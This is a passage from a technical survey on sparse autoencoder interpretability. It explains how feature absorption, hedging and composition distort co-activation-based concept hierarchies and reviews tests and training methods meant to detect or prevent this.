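Suppose activations contain only two concepts, the parent "animal" and the child "dog", represented by perpendicular unit vectors $p$ and $c$. The child never occurs without the parent. On 90% of inputs neither concept is present and the activation is zero. On 9% only the parent is present and the activation is $p$. On the remaining 1% both are present and the activation is $p + c$.

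A faithful SAE has one feature for each concept, with decoder directions $p$ and $c$. On a child input, both features fire with a strength of 1. An absorbed SAE keeps the direction $p$ but replaces $c$ with $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, which points along the sum. On a child input only this second feature fires, with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, and the reconstruction is again perfect:

$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}} = p+c$$

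The encoder must now switch the first feature off on child inputs. The row $p-c$ does this, because $(p-c)\cdot p = 1$ but $(p-c)\cdot(p+c) = 0$. The row $\sqrt{2}\,c$ makes the second feature fire only on child inputs.

| | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean L0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L1 cost of a child input | 2 | 1.41 |
| Activation coverage | 1 | 0 |
| Lift | 10 | 0 |
| Jaccard | 0.10 | 0 |
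| Phi | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| Cosine of the decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the absorbed one under either L0 or L1. Its parent and child features look mutually exclusive, because in 100,000 inputs we would expect 90 joint firings by chance and find none. Any graph that links features by high co-activation will therefore miss the pair. A test for negative association would detect the missing joint firings, but it could not distinguish "animal" and "dog" from "cat" and "dog".

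The decoder directions have become more similar, which is a clue to absorption. But ordinary feature splitting can also produce a high cosine between features that don't fire together, so this pattern isn't proof.

The more children a parent feature has, the more of its inputs it loses to them. If every animal in the text belongs to a species with its own absorbing feature, the "animal" feature never fires. This may be why an SAE can have features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation. If a few inputs remain, the parent can fire less often than its children. It may still fire in the same documents as they do, on different tokens, but a rule that treats the more frequent feature as the parent would reverse the link.

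Chanin and colleagues also prove that the loss falls steadily on the way to full absorption. They let the parent fire at $1-\delta$ on child inputs and give the child feature the decoder direction $c + \delta p$. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the L1 cost of a child input is $2-\delta$. This cost falls to 1 instead of 1.41 because their proof lets decoder directions grow longer. If we fix their length at one, the cost is

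$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which also falls all the way from $\delta=0$ to $\delta=1$. Gradient descent can therefore reach absorption in small steps. The L0 doesn't fall until the parent is completely off, but SAEs without an L1 penalty aren't immune. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 artificial concepts, with an average of two active features per input, and it showed the same pattern. Absorption frees a place among the active features, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else.

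### Toy models with known concepts

The forum post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tests the argument by training SAEs with four features on artificial data containing four concepts, represented by perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, a single feature fired on inputs with both, at a strength of 1.42, almost exactly $\sqrt{2}$.

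In the post's next experiment, the child concept occurred without the parent 5% of the time. With an L1 coefficient of 0.005, both features fired on an input with both concepts, though the parent feature's strength fell from 1.00 to 0.61. With a coefficient of 0.02, only the child feature fired. If these sample inputs are typical, raising the penalty fourfold reduced activation coverage from 0.95 to 0, even though the relationship between the concepts hadn't changed. On inputs with the child alone, the child feature, which had absorbed the parent concept, fired at 0.70 and so added about half a unit of a parent concept that wasn't there. Under the stronger penalty, the reduction in L1 loss from firing one feature instead of two outweighed this error.

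Soft absorption sometimes occurred when the parent concept varied in strength: the parent feature fired weakly alongside the child feature instead of switching off.

Absorption requires a feature's encoder and decoder directions to differ. In the example above, the parent's decoder direction is $p$ but its encoder row is $p-c$. The post therefore also tests an SAE with tied weights, which force each feature to use the same direction for encoding and decoding. The tied SAE recovered the true concepts, even with ten concepts in nine dimensions, though its reconstruction was imperfect in that case.

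Tied weights worked less well when the number of features didn't match the number of concepts. In follow-up experiments with 20 concepts and five features, a tied SAE blended a parent concept into the features for its two children. Tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B also showed signs of mixed concepts. An SAE trained on a language model almost certainly has fewer features than the model has concepts, so the success with four concepts is probably weak evidence that tied weights would work there.

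### First letters in Gemma

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used spelling, because its hierarchy is known in advance. Every token "short", for example, is also a token that starts with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word. They trained a probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at the new word, then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

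In a layer 3 SAE with 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on " short". Feature 1085 fires on " short" and other forms of the word instead. The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the cosine for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

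Ablating feature 1085, the "short" feature, made the model much less confident that "short" starts with S, while ablating any other feature had little effect. The large effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test. The model was therefore using the spelling information that feature 1085 had absorbed.

A co-activation graph for this SAE would leave "short" out of the S family, though it might include many other words. Decoder similarity would also be a weak guide. The cosine is 0.12, far below the 0.71 in the smallest case, presumably because most of feature 1085's direction represents the word itself.

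To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues compute an absorption rate in four steps:

1. Find the main features for a letter. A second feature, such as one for capital L, counts if adding it raises the F1 score of a classifier by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens on which none of these features fires but the probe still recognises the letter, and sample up to 200 per letter.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active feature. A token counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one's.
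4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly as starting with the letter.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. First-letter features in low-L0 SAEs rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many right ones, while those in high-L0 SAEs did the opposite. Two SAEs for the same layer can therefore differ in activation coverage because of their sparsity alone.

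The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out tokens where several features share the absorbed direction and tokens where the main feature fires weakly. The metric also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to the end of the prompt, so changing the word's own activation has little effect.

### Later measurements

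*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE evaluations, includes a version of the test that works at any layer. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, it replaces ablation with each feature's contribution to the probe direction. Chanin and colleagues had suggested measuring this as

$$\frac{f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot w)}{x \cdot w}$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction. The fraction is the share of the probe's signal that feature $i$ supplies. This is faster to compute than an ablation, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports separate SAEBench scores for partial and full absorption, which matters here because only full absorption removes joint firings entirely.

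In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), SAEs for four layers of Gemma-2-2B had absorption scores of 24 to 36 out of 100, with a spread of about 20 points in each layer. Transcoders with an extra linear connection scored 6 to 8 points lower in three of the layers and 27 points higher in the fourth. The differences of 6 to 8 points mean little with such a large spread. Some of the spread may come from the letters, since Chanin and colleagues found that absorption varied widely between them.

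It is also unclear how much the absorption score varies between repeated tests of the same SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured this variation for other SAEBench scores and found that some varied by 0.2% between random seeds and one by 23%. The study left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

First letters are easy to check, but they are an unusual hierarchy, so an absorption rate measured on spelling may not carry over to animals or professions. However, *C$^{2}$R* (2026) analyses more than 4,500 absorption pairs from SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that absorption affects many features.

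### Too few features

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow SAEs, which may suffer less from absorption than wide ones, have a different problem called hedging. When an SAE has no room for two correlated concepts, it tends to blend part of one into the feature for the other.

We can see why by allowing only one feature in the "animal" and "dog" example. Suppose its weights are tied and its direction $\ell$ has length one. It reconstructs an input $x$ as $(\ell\cdot x)\,\ell$, with an error of $\lVert x\rVert^2 - (\ell\cdot x)^2$. The best direction is the one with the largest average $(\ell\cdot x)^2$, which is the leading eigenvector of

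$$0.09\,pp^\top + 0.01\,(p+c)(p+c)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

in coordinates where the first axis is $p$ and the second is $c$. This eigenvector points along $p + 0.11\,c$, so the "animal" feature contains a little "dog". Tilting the direction slightly towards $c$ reduces the error on child inputs in proportion to the tilt, but increases it on parent-only inputs only by the square of the tilt. Some tilt therefore always pays if the child ever occurs.

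*Feature Hedging* reports the same pattern in trained SAEs. When the child appeared with the parent a fifth of the time, the single feature contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. A stronger L1 penalty didn't remove the child component, because the feature fires on the same inputs with or without it. When the two concepts were negatively correlated, the feature contained a negative amount of the second concept. When they were independent, it contained only the first.

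To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unchanged copy on the same text. If the old features had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones now represent, their decoder directions should move more along the new features' directions than along random ones. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b with 128 to 65,536 features, this effect was much larger at 4,096 features and below, but it never reached zero. Making an SAE narrower therefore replaces absorption with hedging. Some training methods try to balance the two.

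With hedging, the child concept often has no feature of its own, so there is no parent-child pair to count. A hedged feature can also fire weakly on inputs that contain only the other concept, which creates joint firings that reflect a correlation in the data.

Hedging might even help find parents. In one case, the researchers added one feature to an SAE with 8,192 features, and the new feature came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files. The "rel" feature is a plausible parent, found without counting joint firings, but this is only one example.

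### Merging concepts that often occur together

An SAE can also lower its sparsity penalty through feature composition, which merges concepts when neither implies the other. For example, an SAE might have features for "red" and "triangle" and a third for "red triangle", which fires alone when both concepts are present. Suppose each concept occurs independently on 20% of inputs. The first two features alone have a combined L0 of 0.40. Adding the third reduces it to 0.36, because the 4% of inputs with both concepts now need one feature instead of two.

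The forum post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examines this idea with artificial data made from sets of combined concepts. Follow-up experiments compared tied and untied weights in an SAE with eight features for four independent concepts, each present on 20% of inputs. With untied weights, one of the spare features represented two concepts together, and the separate features for those concepts stayed off when it fired. With tied weights, the SAE used four features and left the others inactive.

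The counts would now make "red" and "triangle" look mutually exclusive, although the two concepts occur together as often as chance predicts, and "red triangle" would look unrelated to either. But if two concepts never occur apart, merging them into one feature isn't really a mistake, because nothing in the data separates them.

*Tree SAE* measures composition by finding each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature and averaging the results. Merging and absorption can both raise this average. A merged "red triangle" feature has a cosine of 0.71 with both "red" and "triangle", and in the simplest case an absorbed child has the same cosine with its parent. We therefore can't tell from the score whether an SAE has merged two unrelated concepts or hidden a real hierarchy.

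Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a different kind of merging, in which the children disappear and the parent remains. In their model, $k$ children are present at once, and each is the parent direction plus a perpendicular part of its own with length $\alpha$. Representing every child takes $k$ features and leaves no error, at a cost of $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of an active feature. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ for the feature and $\alpha^2 k$ for the error. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

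$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This kind of merging cannot happen when only one child is present. A single token usually names one thing, so merging seems more likely in activations that summarise a longer text, such as a list of fruits.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-160m with families of concepts from WordNet. SAE decoder directions followed the predicted ordering in families they hadn't used to develop the test, with partial correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. But they had chosen this measure after their original one turned out to depend mostly on family size. Adding a child's direction to the model's activations changed its output as much as adding the parent's, so the results don't show that the parent has a separate feature.

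They also argue that hedging can't explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of typical features were very similar, with a median cosine of 0.94. But according to *Feature Hedging*, hedging changes both directions in the same way, so a high cosine doesn't rule it out. This similarity would be better evidence against strong absorption, which makes the two directions differ.

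### Larger artificial datasets

Training may not always reach the lowest-loss solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on 256 artificial concepts in 64 dimensions and varied how many of 128 possible parent-child pairs were nested. In theory, the best solution for two nested concepts has one feature for the parent and one for the sum of the two, as in the smallest case above. But in 200 training runs, and another 3,300 with a faster training method, no SAE recovered all the concepts and none had a feature that met the study's definition of a merged pair, and even nesting every pair made little difference.

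The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with features that mostly matched no single concept. Their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. In the runs with 256 features, roughly 75 to 120 fired on an average input, which contained at most eight concepts. If each feature fires on 48% of inputs, two unrelated features fire together on 23% by chance, so counting their joint firings would reveal very little about the concepts.

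These results don't contradict the findings on first letters, because SAEs for language models are far sparser. Even an L0 of 160 means that only 1% of 16,000 features are active. Plascencia also used a plain L1 penalty, and nesting a concept made it 32 times rarer, so the effect of nesting is hard to separate from the effect of rarity. The study still shows that a proof about the best possible SAE for two concepts doesn't necessarily describe a trained SAE with hundreds of concepts.

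In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created a larger artificial dataset meant to resemble a language model more closely. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of them belong to 128 trees in which a child occurs only with its parent. None of the five SAE designs they trained, each with 4,096 features, recovered the concepts perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched the concepts best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly.

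Because the true trees are known, researchers could build a co-activation graph from each of these SAEs and count the real parent-child links it misses. They could then check whether the missing links come from absorption or from concepts that have no feature of their own.

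## When firing together does not make a parent and child

Besides missing real parents because of absorption, co-activation counts can produce false ones. Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements for a concept hierarchy, and activation coverage measures only one of them. The others include requirements that the child be more specific than the parent and that siblings resemble each other. A pair of features can have perfect coverage and still fail these.

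### Co-firing without a hierarchy

Features often fire together because they share a topic. Features for integrals and for proofs fire in the same mathematics chapters, but neither concept is a kind of the other. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds co-occurrence graphs from textbooks and says they answer "a corpus question", namely what a feature tends to appear with. Two features co-occur in its chapter-level graph if each fires in at least one sentence of the same chapter.

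Grammar and position have a similar effect. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes features in early layers of Gemma 2 2B that respond mostly to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Such a feature may well fire whenever a feature for "parliament" does, because "parliament" is a noun. It would then be a parent in a hierarchy of grammatical categories, but not in one of political concepts. Likewise, a feature that fires at the start of sentences would fire whenever a feature for "However" does.

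A dense feature can co-activate with other features without being related to them. The three DINO features that fire across the entire dataset fire whenever any other feature does.

Very weak activations can also count as joint firings. In the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues, which puts a small group of child features under each top-level feature, the word "Bayesian" activates a top-level feature for words containing "ay" at 0.15. It also activates one of that feature's children, for words ending in "-zey" or "-vey", at 0.000015. The child has little to do with "Bayesian", and its activation is ten thousand times weaker than the parent's, but with a cut-off at zero the two still count as firing together.

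Finally, some concepts merely appear together in a dataset. Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics and hope co-occur in Tulu, a collection of texts for training chat models. One plausible reason is a stock phrase at the end of solutions, such as "I hope it is correct".

### Two false parents

*Tree SAE* examines two false parents in SAEs for layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. Both SAEs have about 24,600 features and an L0 of 32. In one SAE, feature 3098 fires on about 20% of tokens, and the researchers could find no meaning in those tokens. They call it a "PCA feature" because its decoder direction is close to the first principal component of the activations. Most of the sparse, interpretable features they checked as its children had a coverage of 1.0, so by this measure it is the parent of many unrelated concepts.

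The other false parent, feature 1343, isn't dense. It fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". By coverage, it has three children. Two are sensible, including one that fires on "Monday". The third, feature 15275, fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature is also weakly active on those tokens, and a cut-off at zero treats weak and strong activations the same.

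Both SAEs are Tree SAEs, in which a child can fire only if its assigned parent does. Perfect coverage would therefore be guaranteed for any pair linked in training, and would not be evidence that the two features are related. But the problem also occurs in a Matryoshka SAE, where one parent had two children with coverage of at least 0.98 each, and one of the two represented an unrelated concept. In an ordinary TopK SAE, all five children of the parent shown were related to it, so high coverage isn't always misleading.

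### The reconstruction condition

To exclude such pairs, the researchers add a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. They reason that a real parent should help to rebuild the child's concept, with the child adding the detail. For a parent $p$ and child $c$, the score is

$$S_{res}(p,c) = \min\left(d_c^{*}\cdot d_c,\; d_c^{*}\cdot d_p\right)$$

Here $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and parent, and $d_c^{*}$ is the direction of the child's concept in the model's activations. All three have length one, so the products are cosines. The pair scores well only if both decoder directions point towards the concept. If the child's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the concept and the parent's has 0.1, the score is 0.1.

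The concept's direction isn't known in advance, so the researchers estimate it with a linear probe. They train the probe to distinguish tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens and use its weights as $d_c^{*}$.

Comparing the two decoder directions wouldn't reliably identify a parent and child. In a faithful SAE, the direction for "dog" may contain only what distinguishes dogs from other animals, which makes it perpendicular to "animal". Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Pairs of random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03.

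The child's encoder row isn't a good substitute for the probe either. In a simplified model, *Tree SAE* shows that training brings the row close to $d_c - k\,d_p$, where $k = d_c\cdot d_p$. The row's dot product with the parent's direction is then $k - k = 0$, whether or not the parent is real.

Both false parents fail the condition. For the ten features with the highest coverage under the PCA feature, the researchers compared each child's probe with the decoder directions of all the SAE's features. The PCA feature ranked very low, only among the top 20,000. The time feature was among the closest matches for its two sensible children but matched the probe for "Republican" and "Democrat" much less well.

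For larger tests, the researchers use ranks instead of a fixed cut-off on the score. A pair passes if both decoder directions are among the five closest to the probe, which would happen to a random parent about once in 5,000 cases. They also took 100 parents in TopK SAEs and paired each with the 20 features it covered best. Pairs with higher coverage passed more often, so the two conditions usually agree.

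### How far to trust the condition

The result depends on how researchers train the probe. In the smallest case of absorption, the activation is zero on 90% of inputs, $p$ ("animal" alone) on 9% and $p+c$ ("animal" and "dog") on 1%. The simplest probe subtracts the average activation without "dog" from the average with it. This gives $0.91p + c$, which has a cosine of 0.67 with the parent's direction $p$. But an unregularised logistic regression, trained for long enough, approaches the direction $c$, because this separates "dog" from "animal" alone by the widest margin. Since $c$ has a cosine of zero with $p$, the condition would reject the true parent. The probe in *Tree SAE* evidently kept enough of the parent's direction to identify the children of the time feature, but another probe might not.

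The condition also assumes that decoder directions show whether concepts are related, which fails for concepts that merely occur together. Suppose that every mention of hope in a dataset comes at the end of a mathematical solution, and that the activation for each mention is the sum of a mathematics direction and a hope direction. "Animal" and "dog" have the same structure. A mathematics feature would have perfect coverage and point towards the probe's direction, so no test on that dataset alone could distinguish it from a real parent.

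Even a weak correlation can affect decoder directions. In one experiment on hedging, Chanin and colleagues trained a single-feature SAE on two concepts. The second concept was present on 20% of inputs with the first and on 10% of those without it, so neither implied the other. With a weak sparsity penalty, the feature for the first concept still picked up part of the second. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports similar mixing when the L0 is too low. On artificial data averaging two active concepts per input, an SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the correct directions, but one with an L0 of 1.8 blended correlated concepts.

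Meeting both conditions is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that overlapping directions themselves make features fire together.

The reconstruction condition can't replace coverage, either. In the same SAE as the time feature, feature 4002 fires on number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly". It ranks second for the "Monday" probe, one place ahead of the time feature, presumably because of the shared letters. Direction alone would therefore make number prefixes a better parent of "Monday" than time. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* gives a more extreme example from a poorly trained SAE on artificial data, where one feature had a cosine of 0.92 with the true direction of its concept but never fired in 500 samples that contained only that concept.

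Finally, the condition and the Tree SAE come from the same researchers. The Tree SAE's training loss makes parents reconstruct the input without their children, and in their simplified model this pushes pairs towards satisfying the condition. The researchers then compare SAE designs by how many pairs pass, which favours their own design but doesn't make the condition wrong. Independent judgements of whether the concepts are related would be a fairer basis for comparison.

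### What dense features do

Dense features such as the PCA feature seem to reflect something in the model's activations rather than training errors, and longer training doesn't get rid of them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When the directions of an equal number of sparse features were removed instead, dense features still appeared.

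The researchers found functions for some of them:

- Some track a token's distance from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some seem to follow the main idea of a passage. In one text, a pair of features separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.
- In the last layers, some promote or suppress tokens that start with a particular letter. They make up about 20% of the dense features in layer 25.
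- Some affect how certain the model is about the next token.

None of these functions makes a feature a general concept that includes the others. Features that follow a passage's main idea are especially hard to place in a co-activation graph. The researchers amplified these features and asked a language model which of two paired ideas the resulting text reflected. For the casino pair, the answer was unclear in only 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 71% when they came from other texts. Over a whole corpus, such a feature could be assigned children from many unrelated topics, even though it has a definite role in each text.

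Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that the two fire at opposite ends of a line. One such pair represents most of the first principal component, and changing the SAE's size or L0 doesn't remove it. This pairing may explain how a feature that fires on only 20% of tokens can cover a child completely. If all of the child's tokens are towards one end of the line, the feature for that end will fire on all of them.

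Removing dense features from a graph of concepts seems reasonable even if they are not noise, because more than half of them remain unexplained and the researchers suspect that some are blends of sparse concepts. A few may be very general concepts, though, and a density cut-off would remove those too.

### Shuffled firings and random networks

A shuffle can show whether two features fire together more often than chance predicts. *CANNs* (2026), a neuroscience toolkit, shifts each neuron's activity in time independently of the others. This preserves how often each neuron fires and how its firings bunch together, but destroys the relative timing between neurons. Researchers could do the same with SAE features by shifting each feature's firings along the text, which is better than scattering them at random because it keeps the bunches intact.

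With 50 shuffles, however, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Among the 134 million pairs in an SAE with 16,384 features, roughly 2.6 million would reach that level by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) raises the same problem for single features, noting that the usual ways of validating them don't control the share of false discoveries.

A shuffle also wouldn't remove either of the false parents. The PCA feature would cover only about 20% of a child's shuffled firings, so its real coverage of 100% would look highly significant. The same is true of pairs that share a topic or a place in the sentence. These features fire together more often than chance, but not because one concept falls under the other. For weak activations like those of the time feature, raising the cut-off and counting again is more useful.

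A stricter test could compare a candidate parent with other features that fire about equally often and check whether they cover the child just as well. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* matches features by frequency for another purpose, and warns that matched features may still differ in syntax, position or meaning. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) controls for more, shuffling the links between genes only among pairs with similar correlations and numbers of neighbours. For SAEs, the equivalent would be to shuffle firings only among tokens with the same position and topic. If a pair still stood out from the shuffled data, neither position nor topic could explain it.

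Whole graphs also need to be compared with a baseline. *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026) studies graphs built from measurements of people. In one dataset, the real graph had a modularity (a measure of how neatly a graph divides into groups) of 0.648, while graphs from artificial data without the claimed groups averaged 0.655. Distinct families in a co-activation graph are therefore not evidence of a hierarchy unless they are more distinct than those in graphs from artificial data without that hierarchy.

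A random network provides another baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many cases, language models could describe the features of the random networks about as well as those of the trained ones. The scores for these descriptions dropped to near chance when the researchers kept the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that much of what makes features interpretable comes from the text.

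Features in the random networks mostly fired on one or a few specific tokens, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A family of features that also appears in a random network needn't reflect anything the model learned. Training contributed to a family that appears only in the trained network, but a model can learn from its training data that two topics occur together, such as hope and mathematics, as easily as it learns that one thing is a kind of another, such as corgis and dogs.

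### Retraining with another seed

Another check is whether a parent-child pair reappears in a second SAE trained on the same activations with a different random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, though many of the others were still interpretable. At that rate, both features would reappear for 9% of pairs if the two reappeared independently, and for at most 30% if they tended to reappear together.

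Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if some feature there had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. Stable features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable ones in at most 5%. The results depended on the type of SAE:

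| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity. More training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs to about 8%, where it levelled off. In a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared.

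The unstable features fired less often than the stable ones and responded more to punctuation and word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less. As a group, though, they covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial concepts, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time but divided the plane differently from run to run, so a feature for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

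This matters for hierarchies because the children of one parent may lie close together in the same way. Two SAEs could then learn the same parent but split it into different children. If a parent-child pair appears in only one of them, the split may be arbitrary, but the parent's concept may still have real subtypes.

The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data for Gemma-2-2B. Only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that another run would find the same features.

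Features with similar directions can still do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed features from two image models and compared the effect with that of removing their closest matches from another seed's SAE. The effects were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed. Li also gives a formula for how much two features' contributions differ at the layer itself, as a share of the size of the first one's:

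$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the features' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li treats a value of up to 0.25 as a match. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the value is at least 0.51 even if the features fire in perfect proportion, so many of the features that Gerasimov and colleagues count as reappearing might fail Li's test. The firing pattern matters most for co-activation, so researchers should match the parent and the child in the second SAE and then remeasure their coverage there.

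Retraining can show that a link was an accident of one training run. It can't remove a correlation in the data, because every SAE sees the same text, or an effect that occurs in every run. The SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable in the table, but that penalty also rewards absorption.

### Counting again on different text

To find out whether two concepts merely accompany each other, researchers need text in which the two can appear separately. They can keep the same SAE and repeat the counts on a second corpus with a different mix of topics. In novels, news and veterinary records alike, a corgi feature should still fire only when the dog feature does. The link between mathematics and hope should weaken in textbooks that don't use the stock phrase, and the link between Croatian and emojis would disappear without the ten texts that created it.

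Coverage is the best measure to compare between the two corpora, because other affinity measures change with the topic mix even when the relation is real. If animals go from 1% of tokens to 5%, the lift of "animal" and "dog" falls from 100 to 20, although every dog is still an animal. The second corpus must also be large enough. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used only 99 prompts, and so many features never fired on them that the co-activation statistics were unreliable.

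A link can survive in a second corpus without being a hierarchy, since both corpora may come from web pages with similar layouts, and dense features are likely to be dense in both. A real link may also disappear because the features work less well on unfamiliar text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers that take an SAE's features as input on eight datasets that differed from their training data, for example in language. These classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on the model's activations. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding irrelevant context or changing a prompt's format altered the set of active features more than small local edits did. Before rejecting a link, researchers should therefore check that the parent feature still fires on clear examples of its concept in the new text.

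## Training that favours general features before specific ones

Checks on a trained SAE can rule out false links between features, but they can't recover true links that absorption has removed from the co-activation data. Some researchers therefore change the training so that general features keep firing alongside specific ones. Matryoshka SAEs train small sets of features to reconstruct the input on their own, and matching pursuit SAEs select features one at a time, but neither design assigns a parent to any feature.

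### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has an ordinary encoder and decoder but a different loss. Researchers choose a list $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing sizes, ending with the full number of features. For each size $m$, the first $m$ features have to reconstruct the input on their own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds up the errors:

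$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{dec} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big) \Big\rVert^2$$

It also includes a standard extra term that revives features that never fire.

The smallest case of absorption shows how this helps. "Animal" (direction $p$) occurs on 10% of inputs, and "dog" (direction $c$) on 1%, always with "animal". Suppose the SAE has two features, with the animal feature first, and the sizes are 1 and 2. On an input with both concepts, the two solutions compare as follows:

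| | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the animal feature | 1 | 0 |
| Strength of the dog feature | 1 | 1.41 |
| Error with the first feature alone | 1 | 2 |
| Error with both features | 0 | 0 |
| L1 cost of both features | 2 | 1.41 |

A standard SAE's loss doesn't include the error of the first feature alone, so the absorbed solution has a lower loss because its L1 penalty is smaller. The nested loss does include that error, and switching off the animal feature adds 1 to it because the dog feature isn't available to supply the missing direction. Absorption reduces the L1 penalty by only $0.59\lambda$, or by $1.59\lambda$ if the penalty also applies to the first feature alone. Even in the second case, absorption lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63.

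The same loss tends to put the general feature first. Used alone, a feature along $p$ removes an average squared error of 0.10 per input, compared with 0.065 for a feature along the sum $p+c$ and 0.01 for one along $c$. But the order depends on how much error a feature removes, which depends on how often and how strongly its concept occurs. A dense feature with no clear meaning can therefore also come early.

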